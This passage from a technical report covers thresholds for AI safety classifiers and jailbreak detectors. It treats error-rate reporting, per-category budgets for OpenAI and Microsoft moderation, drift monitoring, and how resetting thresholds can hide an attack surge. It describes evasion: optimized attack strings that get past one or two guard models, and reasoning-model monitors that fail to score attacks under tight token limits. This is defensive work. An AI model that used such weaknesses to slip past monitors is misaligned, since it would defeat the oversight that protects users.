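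These figures don't carry over directly to commercial systems. The chat models are small and old, and the detectors are research prototypes, some of which Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt to models they weren't built for. Real services may also receive traffic unlike ToxicChat and WildChat, and WildChat's benign labels were assigned automatically. The results are probably too favourable in one respect, because the attacks were published prompts that nobody had adjusted to evade the detectors. The TPR also measures the share of attack prompts the detectors catch, not how much harm they prevent. When Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three contained help that someone could act on.

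### Changing the reference data

MTK's scores depend on its reference bank as well as on the chatbot and the prompt. To measure the bank's effect, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 malicious prompts with examples in the form of the added-string attacks. None of these examples were in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. After each replacement, they refitted the detector and reset the threshold to give an FPR of 5%. The entries below are averages over three versions of each bank.

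| Model | Added-string attacks: original bank | Control | With similar examples | Other eleven families: original bank | Control | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

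On Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new examples let MTK catch most or all attacks from a family it had almost always missed. Detection of the other families fell by six or seven points on Llama 3 and Vicuna. On Llama 2, the other families did about as well as in the control, so the loss there came from replacing prompts, regardless of what replaced them. On Mistral, the TPR for the other families fell to 9.5%, and MTK caught no more of the attacks that the new examples were meant to help it catch.

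MTK scores a prompt by how unusual its pattern of neighbours across the layers is for a benign prompt, not simply by how closely it resembles malicious examples. Adding attack examples to the reference bank therefore changes the pattern for every prompt, including harmless ones, and the FPR at the old threshold is no longer known. An operator who changes the reference data has to score the benign tuning set again and set a new threshold, just as after retraining a classifier.

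Even with the test prompts fixed and each bank drawn at random from the same sources, MTK's TPR for the added-string attacks on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bank. Tehabsim and colleagues caution that the variation between banks was not always larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. They also ran MTK with 50 random seeds, which determine the bank and the sample of attacks. By average AUROC, the seed in MTK's released code ranked first on three models and second on Llama 2. They don't speculate about how MTK's developers chose that seed, but the original results would have shown MTK close to its best.

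### What to report with an error rate

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend that developers report the FPR measured on realistic traffic and the TPR for each attack family at a strict budget, with AUROC as a supplement. A claim such as "90% detection at 1% FPR" omits most of what an operator needs to judge it. The 1% may be the target on the tuning set or the rate measured on separate data, and in the tests with Dolly thresholds the two differed by up to a factor of six.

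The description of the tuning data should cover its source, its size, how the developer confirmed that it was benign, and whether anything from the same source went into the classifier's training or reference data. Stating how many tuning examples were above the threshold also helps readers see whether the threshold is fragile, as it would be if it rested on three examples.

Every measured false-positive rate needs a confidence interval. At the 1% budget, Tehabsim and colleagues measured false-positive rates between 0.4% and 2.0%, or two to ten flags on 500 prompts. Five flags would have matched the target exactly, but the 95% interval for five in 500 runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. An operator with a million exchanges a day can get a much narrower interval from one day of shadow deployment. If the classifier flags 1,000 exchanges, the flag rate, which puts a ceiling on the false-positive rate, has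 a standard error of only about 3% of its value.

Intervals matter even more for attack families, which are often small. One of the twelve contained only 19 prompts. MTK caught 14 of them on Llama 2, a TPR of 74% with a 95% interval from 49% to 91%. This family counted as much toward the average as families with 500 prompts. The average also depends on which families the developer includes, so adding easy ones would raise it without improving the detector.

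An interval calculated from the prompts in one family does not apply to other kinds of attack. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, the linear probe ranked prompts well on held-out parts of its own reference data but missed much of several families absent from that data. A developer can estimate this weakness by leaving a whole attack family out of the training and reference data, setting the threshold as usual, and measuring the TPR on that family.

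## One threshold or one for each harm category

When a harm classifier scores hate, violence, self-harm and other categories separately, the operator can apply one threshold to all the scores or choose one for each category. A single threshold works like a threshold on the highest category score.

### How categories differ

Harm categories differ most obviously in severity. An operator should accept far more false flags to catch sexual content involving a child than to catch an insult, and cannot make that distinction with a single threshold.

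Categories also differ in how common they are and how well a classifier can recognize them. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service. The table shows how often each category appeared in random samples of OpenAI's production traffic, and the AUPRC of one version of the classifier on production messages.

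| Category | Share of random samples | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 0.94 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 0.45 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 0.64 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 0.44 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 0.91 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 0.62 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.85 |

Sexual content was 50 times as common as hateful threats, but rare categories weren't always the hardest to detect. Harassment was the second most common category and had one of the lowest AUPRCs. Hateful threats were the rarest and had one of the highest, though that value may be based on very few examples, since the validation set had only about 5,500 messages.

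The scores of benign messages also differ by category. Early versions of the classifier gave the phrase "black women" a high score for hate, so harmless messages about identity groups would have been common among the highest hate scores but not among the highest self-harm scores. Suppose 0.09% of benign messages score above 0.9 for hate and 0.01% do for weapons. With a single threshold of 0.9, hate then accounts for up to nine-tenths of the false positives, although the operator never chose that split.

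### The case for a single threshold

An operator with 13 categories who treats prompts and responses separately has 26 thresholds to set, test and reset whenever the classifier changes. A mistake in any of them could go unnoticed, especially in a category where the classifier rarely flags anything.

Separate thresholds also need more data. If the operator divides a total false-positive budget of 0.1% equally among 13 categories, each gets about 0.008%, so a tuning set of 10,000 benign messages has on average less than one message above each threshold. Getting ten above each takes about 130,000 messages. With a single threshold on the highest score, the operator can estimate its false-positive rate equally precisely from only 10,000.

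A single threshold is also unaffected by disputes about the boundaries between categories. OpenAI, for example, counts abuse of a religious group as hate but abuse of chess players as harassment. With a single threshold, labellers only need to agree that a message is harmful, even if they disagree about its category.

### How category flags add up

If the software acts on a flag in any category, a benign message has several chances to trigger one. Let $\alpha_c$ be the false-positive rate of category $c$, measured on messages that are benign in every category. The union bound limits the combined rate:

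$$\max_c \alpha_c \;\le\; \text{FPR}_{\text{any}} \;\le\; \sum_c \alpha_c$$

The combined false positive rate (FPR) can't exceed the sum of the categories' FPRs, because the sum counts every wrongly flagged exchange at least once. With 13 categories at 0.1% each, the combined FPR can reach 1.3%. On a service with one million exchanges a day, nearly all benign, that would be about 13,000 false flags. An operator who measured 0.1% for each category separately might expect only 1,000.

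The combined rate reaches the upper limit only if no benign message gets flags in two categories. If the categories' errors were independent, the rate would be $1-0.999^{13}$, or 1.29%, which is hardly lower. Overlapping errors make more of a difference. If $\bar m$ is the average number of categories flagged on a wrongly flagged message, then

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{\sum_c \alpha_c}{\bar m}$$

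so the combined rate is 0.65% when each of these messages gets two flags on average. Overlap is likely because some categories contain others. Seven of OpenAI's 13 categories are narrower versions of the other six, such as graphic violence within violence. If every false flag in a narrow category also came with one in its parent category, the combined rate could not exceed 0.6%.

An operator can measure the combined false positive rate, including the effect of overlap between categories, by running all the thresholds on the same benign tuning set and counting the messages with at least one flag. To keep that rate within budget while giving each category the same false positive rate, the operator can replace each score with the share of benign messages that score at least as high in that category. The operator then flags any message whose smallest share is at or below a cutoff, and lowers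 the cutoff until the combined rate fits the budget.

### Dividing one false-positive budget

Giving each category the same FPR is simple, but it ignores severity, base rates and what each category's classifier can do with the budget. To include them, let $\pi_c$ be the base rate of category $c$ and $w_c$ a weight for how bad a miss is there compared with the other categories. $\text{TPR}_c(\alpha_c)$ is the detection rate that an FPR of $\alpha_c$ buys, which is the category's ROC curve. The operator wants to maximize the severity-weighted harm caught,

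$$\sum_c w_c\,\pi_c\,\text{TPR}_c(\alpha_c) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_c \alpha_c \le \alpha$$

By the union bound, this condition keeps the combined FPR within the total budget $\alpha$.

Suppose the operator moves a tiny amount of budget $\varepsilon$ from category $a$ to category $b$. The loss is $\varepsilon\,w_a\pi_a\text{TPR}_a'(\alpha_a)$ and the gain is $\varepsilon\,w_b\pi_b\text{TPR}_b'(\alpha_b)$, where $\text{TPR}'$ is the slope of the ROC curve. The move is worthwhile whenever the gain is larger. ROC curves usually flatten as the FPR rises, so each move brings the two products closer together. No further move helps once

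$$w_c\,\pi_c\,\text{TPR}_c'(\alpha_c) = \lambda$$

with the same $\lambda$ for every category that receives any budget. A category whose product is below $\lambda$ even at the steepest part of its curve gets nothing.

An invented service has three harm categories. Benign scores in each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores have the same spread around a higher mean.

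| Category | Harmful exchanges per million benign ones | Severity weight | Mean harmful score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.9998 |
| Harassment | 5,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Weapons | 50 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.98 |

The total budget is 0.3%. The table compares an equal split with the best division.

| Category | Equal split: FPR | Equal split: caught | Harm caught by one more false flag | Best division: FPR | Best division: caught |
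|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.1% | 9,720 | 0.19 | 0.017% | 9,210 |
| Harassment | 0.1% | 690 | 0.65 | 0.010% | 210 |
| Weapons | 0.1% | 23 | 5.9 | 0.273% | 29 |

When each category gets an equal share of the allowed false flags, allowing one more for weapons catches an average of 5.9 more units of severity-weighted harm. Allowing one more for sexual content catches only 0.19, because the classifier already finds 97% of that content. Harassment also gains little, because the classifier separates it so poorly from harmless messages. The best division therefore gives weapons 91% of the allowed false flags, although it is by far the rarest category. Allowing one more false flag in any category then catches about 2.3 more units, and the total harm caught rises by 14%, from 34,300 to 39,000 units.

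The operator catches six more weapons exchanges and misses about 510 more exchanges with sexual content and 480 more with harassment. Whether that is an improvement depends on the weight of 1,000. With a weight of 100, the best split would be 0.05% for sexual content, 0.14% for harassment and 0.11% for weapons, which catches only 1% more harm than an equal split. If the right weight is 100 and the operator uses the split for 1,000, the service catches 6% less harm than with an equal split. An operator who can't say roughly how the severities compare may do better with an equal split.

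The rule also implies that every category should have the same threshold if all categories are equally severe and each score is an accurate probability. The slope of the ROC curve at a threshold is the likelihood ratio of a message with that score. When harm is rare, multiplying this ratio by the base rate gives roughly the odds that the message is harmful, so the best division makes severity times odds equal in every category. In the example, severity differs so much that the best thresholds correspond to probabilities of 70% for sexual content, 54% for harassment and 0.23% for weapons.

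With accurate probabilities, an operator can also multiply each category's probability by its severity weight, add the results and set one threshold on the total. This method accounts for overlap because the operator tunes the threshold on whole messages, but it is sensitive to errors in the most severe category. If the classifier overstates the probability of weapons content by one percentage point, the total rises by 10 units, as much as ten certain cases of sexual content would add.

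### Rare categories

Finding the best division requires a base rate and an ROC curve for each category, and the rarest categories have the least data for both. At the rates Markov and colleagues measured, 5,500 random messages would include about 82 with sexual content, five about self-harm and one or two hateful threats. Even the base rates are uncertain, because elsewhere in the same paper Markov and colleagues put self-harm at 0.04% and hateful threats at 0.017% of sampled user prompts, about half the rates in the table.

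Five examples provide little evidence for where to set a threshold. If an operator sets it to catch four of the five, the true recall could easily be anywhere between 28% and 95%. Replacing one example with another could change the threshold substantially.

More labelling helps, but finding 100 hateful threats at a rate of 0.03% takes about 330,000 random messages. Markov and colleagues used active learning to raise the share of hateful threats among labelled messages to 0.67%, which reduces the number of labels needed to about 15,000. They labelled some messages at random, some that the current classifier scored highly and some that it scored near 0.5, where it was unsure. Such a sample is good for training but misleading for setting a threshold, because it leaves out most of the harmful messages that the classifier scored low. The measured recall is then too high, and a threshold set for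 a required recall is too high to achieve it. The operator can correct this by recording each message's chance of selection and weighting the message by the inverse of that chance, but a few low-scoring messages will then have most of the total weight.

Markov and colleagues also asked a language model to write new examples based on the few real ones they had, and sent the new examples to labellers. This noticeably improved the classifier. Generated examples are a weaker substitute for real ones in a tuning set than in a training set.

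Another remedy is to pool related categories and give them one threshold. Hateful threats and threatening harassment, for example, differ mainly in whom the speaker threatens. Pooling assumes that the classifier gives both kinds similar scores, and even a few examples can cast doubt on that assumption. If it holds, the chance that five examples from the rare category all score below the related category's median is only 1 in 32.

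An operator can also let the related categories inform the estimate without fully determining it. Suppose their recall at a given threshold averages 80% and typically varies by about nine percentage points. A Beta distribution with parameters $a=16$ and $b=4$ describes that knowledge and counts for as much as 20 examples. If the classifier catches $k$ of $n$ examples in the rare category, the estimated recall is

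$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

With two caught out of five, the estimate is 72% instead of 40%. With 20 caught out of 50, it drops to 51%, because the category's own data outweighs the prior. If related categories differ a lot, $a$ and $b$ should be smaller. The estimate will be too high if rare and severe content is harder to detect than the milder content in related categories.

The most dependable remedy is to set the threshold on benign data alone. The operator gives the rare category a share of the false-positive budget, applies the quantile rule, and then checks the resulting threshold against the few known harmful messages. If the classifier misses three of five, the category needs a better classifier or a larger share of the budget.

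### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

OpenAI's moderation service returns scores for 13 categories, and OpenAI describes each score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in that category. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) makes the stronger claim that the scores "more accurately represent the probability" of a policy violation than the previous model's scores did.

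OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) doesn't give the evidence needed to test that claim. It reports the AUPRC for each category on public text data, from tests OpenAI ran when it released the model.

| Category | AUPRC | Narrower category | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Involving minors | 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent | 0.826 |
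| | | Instructions | 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening | 0.711 |
| Illicit | 0.747 | Violent | 0.725 |

AUPRC depends only on how the scores rank messages, so it doesn't measure whether the scores are accurate probabilities. Each of the seven narrower categories has a lower AUPRC than its parent category, perhaps partly because it contains fewer positive examples. An operator who bases expectations for threatening harassment on results for harassment in general would therefore probably be too optimistic.

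Neither the guide nor the developer document gives the thresholds used to set the flags, or any false-positive rates. An operator who blocks every flagged message therefore can't predict the combined false-positive rate and has to measure it.

Developers' reports suggest that the cut-offs in OpenAI's moderation service differ between categories. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reports that the service flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35. One respondent asserts that the cut-offs are not 0.5 and guesses that OpenAI tuned them by hand. In OpenAI's example, a score of 0.377 for graphic violence was not flagged. Unless OpenAI changed the cut-offs between these two results, the one for violence is at most 0.35 and the one for graphic violence is above 0.377. Operators can use their own logs to narrow these ranges,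 since each cut-off lies between the highest score without a flag and the lowest score with one.

Another forum thread, *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, includes a message from a Brazilian company's customer saying that the time clock had failed to register some employees. The Portuguese verb for clocking in can also mean "to beat", and the service flagged the message for violence with a score of 0.356. Another developer found that an instruction to respond in the style of *The Simpsons* scored 35% for violence.

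These are false flags, but they don't show that the scores are wrong. If a score of 0.35 is an accurate probability, about two-thirds of the messages that receive it are harmless. A cut-off there makes sense if a miss is about twice as bad as a false flag. That may suit a service that sends flagged messages to a reviewer better than one that blocks them. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

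The developer in Brazil responded by blocking only messages that scored above 0.5 in any category. That stops the false flags for violence at 0.35, but it also treats a miss as no worse than a false flag in every category, including sexual content involving minors. The developer in the thread about images proposed a separate threshold for each category, with zero tolerance for sexual content involving minors and more tolerance for violence or revealing clothes. That fits the differences in severity better, although a threshold of literally zero would flag everything.

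No threshold can make up for a category the classifier doesn't check. OpenAI's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, and an image sent without text gets a score of 0, which an operator could easily mistake for a sign that the image is safe. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* warns that the moderation service is no substitute for dedicated detection of child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI offers approved organisations a separate image classifier for it.

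### Microsoft's severity levels

Microsoft's content filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and return severity levels, whereas OpenAI returns probabilities. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories*, the level indicates how severe the consequences of showing the content would be. The service rates text from 0 to 7 or on a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and rates images only on the shorter scale.

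The cost-based rule requires both the probability of harm and its severity. OpenAI's score covers the probability, and Microsoft's level covers the severity. A Microsoft customer can't distinguish a text that is certainly of medium severity from one that is probably harmless but might be extremely dangerous. OpenAI's customers can see how confident the model is that a text is violent, but only the narrower categories give any indication of how bad the violence is.

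In Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, an operator sets a threshold for each harm category and can set different ones for prompts and responses. The threshold can be off, low, medium or high, and every setting except off flags content at that severity or above. Low therefore flags the most content and high the least. Microsoft has this backwards when it describes low as the "least restrictive" setting and high as the most restrictive, so an operator who chooses high to be strict gets the most permissive setting other than off.

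Operators can set a separate threshold for each category, but Microsoft's defaults are the same for all four, medium for text models and low for image generation. The same level doesn't imply equal harm in different categories. Microsoft's examples of medium severity include a one-sentence mention of consensual sex and advice on killing a stranger without getting caught. The default setting blocks both. An operator who wants to allow fiction for adults can raise the threshold for sexual content to high and keep the violence threshold at medium.

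Microsoft's *Transparency Note* gives no general accuracy figure because accuracy depends on the customer's use and data. It suggests lower thresholds for children's games than for games aimed at adults, and recommends adjusting the thresholds after testing, starting with perhaps 50 items per category. Fifty items can reveal a badly wrong threshold, but even if all 50 were benign and none were flagged, the test would show only that the false positive rate is below about 6%.

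With so few settings, an operator can try every combination, even though they can't make the slopes equal across categories. Four settings in each of four categories give 256 combinations. Once the service has rated a labelled sample, a short program can calculate the combined FPR and the severity-weighted detection for each combination, counting overlapping flags correctly.

Other companies base their defaults on Microsoft's levels. WSO2, which makes software that routes requests to AI models, blocks text by default starting at level 3 for self-harm, level 4 for hate and violence, and level 5 for sexual content. WSO2 treats self-harm as the most serious category, but its defaults illustrate a risk of setting thresholds by category name alone. Microsoft's example of self-harm at level 3 is a message from someone who is grieving for a friend who died by suicide, describes thoughts of self-harm,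 and asks for advice. WSO2's default would block that message, while Microsoft's default for text models would allow it.

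## Updating thresholds as traffic, attacks and models change

A threshold suits the traffic, the attacks and the software versions on which the operator set it, and all of these change after deployment.

### Four kinds of change

Benign users may start using the service differently, for instance when many chemistry students join. The share of harmful traffic may rise or fall while the kinds of messages stay the same. Attackers may find methods that produce lower scores. A developer may release a new version of the classifier or of the chatbot it protects. The table shows examples of the first three changes at the strict threshold, on the service with one million exchanges a day.

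| Change | FPR | TPR | Flags per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 80% | 1,080 | 7% |
| Benign traffic becomes harder to judge | 0.3% | 80% | 3,080 | 3% |
| Harmful exchanges rise from 100 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 80% | 1,800 | 44% |
| New attacks evade the classifier | 0.1% | 20% | 1,020 | 2% |

New attacks are the hardest of these to notice. The classifier misses 60 more harmful exchanges a day, but this lowers the daily number of flags by only 60, and chance alone makes that number vary by about 33 from day to day.

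Updating either the classifier or the chatbot can change both error rates at once. A new classifier version scores the same text differently. A new chatbot version changes the replies that a guard model reads, and Llama Guard's calibration error varied widely depending on which chatbot wrote the reply. If the classifier is a linear probe, updating the chatbot also changes the activations that the probe uses to calculate its score.

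### Monitoring without labels

The flag rate is the easiest signal to watch, and score quantiles add detail. For example, an operator that handles one million messages a day can record the score that 1% of them exceed. Because 10,000 messages lie above that score, it is much less noisy than the score that 0.1% exceed. It also shows whether scores have moved in general or only near the threshold.

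A distance between score distributions combines changes at every score in one number. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between recent scores and a fixed reference sample:

$$D = \max_x \bigl|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$. To choose the alarm level, Leong ran the monitor on 50 unchanged streams, recorded the largest distance in each, and took the 97th percentile. The monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts in the experiment without a false alarm on a matching unchanged stream. With windows of 100 scores, detection took about 40 messages on average. The test was fairly easy because the streams switched from benign prompts to mostly harmful ones. On more varied production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until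 Leong reset the alarm level on representative data.

The distance is also a poor way to monitor a strict threshold. If the FPR triples from 0.1% to 0.3%, the two curves differ by only 0.002 at the threshold. Two windows of 100 scores from identical traffic differ by more than 0.19 about one time in 20, so the monitor would miss a change that the daily flag count would reveal at once.

None of these signals identifies the cause of a change. A higher flag rate can mean more attacks or more false flags, but reviewing 100 flagged messages usually shows which. In the table, about 44 of the 100 would be harmful after the rise in harmful traffic, compared with three after the change in benign traffic.

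Operators should also count missing scores. Leong found that reasoning models used as monitors returned no valid score when their limit on generated tokens was too low, and that software could treat the empty answer as a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned 0 valid scores out of 100. o3 needed 46 tokens to score half of the benign prompts but 117 to score half of the harmful prompts with an added attack string. A tight limit can therefore stop the monitor from scoring attacks while it still scores most ordinary messages.

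Disagreement with a second classifier is another signal that needs no labels. Leong optimized attack strings against one classifier until it scored 49 harmful prompts as safe. Llama Guard, which the attack had not targeted, flagged 37 of the 49, and another classifier flagged 46. The signal is weaker against an attacker who knows about both models. An attack optimized with full access to two closely related classifiers brought both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts.

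*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) uses a classifier's internal representations to estimate how likely each verdict is to conflict with the operator's policy. A change in these estimates can signal drift without new labels. In one test, the method detected all ten simulated attack campaigns, each from a harm category absent from its training data. When drift occurs, the system first updates the layer that makes the estimates. It fine-tunes the classifier only if that update fails to fix the problem within a fixed number of labels. Most drift episodes in the study needed no fine-tuning.

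### Reviewing messages above and below the threshold

Reviewers can measure precision by labeling flagged messages, but to find out how much harm the classifier misses, they must also read some of the messages it let through. On the example service, only 20 of about 999,000 unflagged exchanges are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none.

The operator can instead divide the messages into score bands and review a larger share of those that score just below the threshold. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the software selected message $i$ for review, and let $y_i$ be 1 if reviewers found it harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimated number of missed harmful messages is

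$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i \text{ reviewed},\; s_i < \theta} \frac{y_i}{q_i}$$

A harmful message that had a one-in-five chance of being selected counts as five, because on average four others like it went unread. The table shows a hypothetical result for one day.

| Score band | Exchanges | Reviewed | Harmful ones found | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,080 | 540 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
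| Just below the threshold | 5,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Middle | 50,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Low | 943,920 | 1,000 | 0 | 944 | 0 |

The estimated TPR is 80 out of 95, or 84%. Reviewers found no harm in the 1,000 exchanges sampled from the lowest band, but at 95% confidence that band could still contain up to about 2,800 harmful ones. A single harmful exchange in that sample would have added 944 to the estimated number of harmful exchanges and cut the estimated TPR to 8%. The method therefore works well for attacks that score just below the threshold but badly for those that score near zero. An operator can improve it by oversampling low-scoring messages that a second classifier flags, as long as every message has a known, nonzero chance of selection. At 200 messages per day, one reviewer would need about 18 days for the 3,540 reviews in the table.

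User reports cost less to collect. *LiSA* (2026) describes a guardrail that improves using such reports, although they are sparse, irregular and sometimes wrong. They are more useful for improving a guardrail than for estimating error rates, because the chance that a given user will report an error is unknown.

### Estimating a changed base rate

If only the share of harmful traffic has changed, the operator can estimate the new share without labelling any new messages. The flag rate $r$ is a mixture of the two error rates, $r = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$, so

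$$\pi = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.1%, a flag rate of 0.9% implies a base rate of 1%. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe this as the standard procedure. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed it into black-box shift estimation, which works for any number of classes:

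$$\hat{w} = \hat{C}^{-1}\hat{\mu}$$

Each entry of $\hat{C}$ is the share of labelled examples with a given verdict and true label. The vector $\hat{\mu}$ contains the share of new traffic that receives each verdict, and $\hat{w}$ contains the ratio of each class's new share to its old one. The matrix $\hat{C}$ only has to be invertible, which for two classes means that the TPR and the FPR differ, so the scores need not be calibrated or even accurate.

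The main assumption, called label shift, is that only the proportions of harmful and benign messages have changed. The base-rate correction needs the same assumption. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which more people fall ill but the symptoms stay the same. Attacks are less likely to fit this assumption, since a sudden surge may well come from a new method that many people have just copied.

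The estimate is also unreliable when harm is rare. Suppose the true base rate is 0.01% and the operator believes the FPR is 0.1%. If the FPR is really 0.12%, the formula gives a base rate of 0.035%, and if it is 0.09%, the formula gives a negative number. Lipton and colleagues note that their method can produce negative weights for rare classes, which they set to zero. A tuning set of 10,000 benign messages leaves far more uncertainty about the FPR than the errors in this example, so the method can detect a rise in the base rate to 1% but can't measure a base rate of 0.01%.

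An operator can check the label shift assumption by estimating the base rate at two thresholds. If the assumption holds, the two estimates would match. If benign traffic changes so that the FPR doubles at both thresholds, the estimated base rate is 0.14% at the strict threshold and 1.07% at the loose one. Lipton and colleagues propose a more general test that reweights the old labelled data and compares it with the new traffic.

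Saerens and colleagues' own method uses all the scores instead of counting flags. It needs scores $p_i$ that are probabilities at a known old base rate $\pi_0$. Starting from $\pi^{(0)}=\pi_0$, it repeats two steps:

$$p_i^{(s)} = \frac{\frac{\pi^{(s)}}{\pi_0}\,p_i}{\frac{\pi^{(s)}}{\pi_0}\,p_i + \frac{1-\pi^{(s)}}{1-\pi_0}\,(1-p_i)}, \qquad \pi^{(s+1)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{(s)}$$

The first step corrects every score for the current estimate of the base rate, and the second averages the corrected scores to get the next estimate. For example, suppose a classifier calibrated on data that was half harmful gives 180 of 1,000 new messages a score of 0.9 and the rest a score of 0.1. The estimates go from 24% to 16%, 13% and 12%, and eventually settle at 10%. Counting flags also gives 10% here, since a threshold of 0.9 has a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 10% and a flag rate of 18%.

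Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data, using a network trained on equal numbers of examples from each class. When the true share was 10%, their method's average estimate was 14.7% and the counting method's was 18.1%. At a true share of 20%, the averages were 21.4% and 24.2%. They also describe a likelihood-ratio test for whether the share has changed. It was significant in all ten runs at each of the eight changed shares, and in none when the share stayed at 50%. These results are encouraging, but the smallest share tested, 10%, was a thousand times the base rate of 0.01%.

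The scores also have to be good probabilities, and many guard models' scores are not. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that the maximum-likelihood method outperformed black-box shift estimation across several datasets when the scores were suitably calibrated first.

Of the three kinds of threshold, only a cost-based one has to change with the base rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting a classifier only after a test shows that a shift has probably occurred. They also note that a longer time window reduces sampling error but includes older traffic.

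### Updating the threshold after every message

Online methods adjust the threshold continuously. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed one for prediction ranges, such as a range for tomorrow's stock-market volatility. For a false-positive budget $\alpha$, the same rule would be

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

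Here $t$ counts benign messages, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the classifier flags message $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The threshold for message $t$ is the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile of the benign tuning scores. A false flag lowers $\alpha_t$ and so raises the threshold, while each benign message that passes lowers the threshold slightly. The step size $\gamma$ determines how fast the threshold moves.

The appeal of the method is that its guarantee doesn't depend on how the traffic changes. After $T$ benign messages,

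$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

so the average error rate approaches the target as $T$ grows. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it covers only the average over the stream. A threshold that causes no false flags for nine days and ten days' worth on the tenth could satisfy it.

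The step size must be chosen carefully when the target is small. Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma=0.005$ with a target of 10%. With that step size and a target of 0.1%, one false flag would move $\alpha_t$ from 0.1% to about −0.4%. The classifier would then flag nothing, not even attacks, until about 800 benign messages had passed. With a step size of 0.00001, a false flag would lower $\alpha_t$ only from 0.1% to 0.099%, but the bound above would guarantee an average within 0.01 percentage points of the target only after about a billion messages.

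The rule also requires the true outcome after each step. For false positives, reviewers can determine this by reading every flagged message, about 1,080 a day on the example service, because an unflagged message can't be a false positive. To apply the rule to missed attacks, they would have to label the unflagged messages too. If an operator skips the review and counts every flag as an error, the rule holds the flag rate constant, whatever share of the flags is correct.

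### How a constant flag rate hides an attack

Suppose an operator resets the threshold every day so that it would have flagged 0.1% of the previous day's million exchanges. This works well on ordinary days because harmful exchanges are too rare to move the threshold much. But if attacks rise from 100 to 10,000 a day and stay there, then from the second day the operator is setting the threshold on traffic that includes the extra attacks.

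| | Ordinary day | Surge, threshold unchanged | Surge, threshold reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flags | 1,000 | about 8,900 | 1,000 |
| Harmful exchanges flagged | about 80 | 8,000 | at most 1,000 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | about 20 | 2,000 | at least 9,000 |
| Flag rate | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 8% | 90% | up to 100% |

With 1,000 flags available, even a perfect classifier could catch only a tenth of the attacks. The reset raised the threshold so far that most attacks scored below it. If the operator had left the threshold alone, the same classifier would have caught 80% of them.

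The failure would look like an improvement on the usual measures. The flag rate stays exactly on target, precision rises from 8% to as much as 100%, and wrongly refused users complain less. The reset also raises the threshold when the base rate rises, whereas the cost-based rule would lower it. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers may have to limit the flags sent to them, but that limit should not determine which messages the software blocks.

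### Tuning on traffic screened as benign

The remedy is to remove harmful messages from the sample before setting the threshold. The classifier's own flags are unsuitable for identifying them, and the error from using those flags grows with each reset. Suppose the operator discards each day's flagged messages and resets the threshold to flag 0.1% of the rest. Each reset moves the threshold past another 0.1% of benign traffic, so after 30 resets the classifier flags about 3% of benign traffic.

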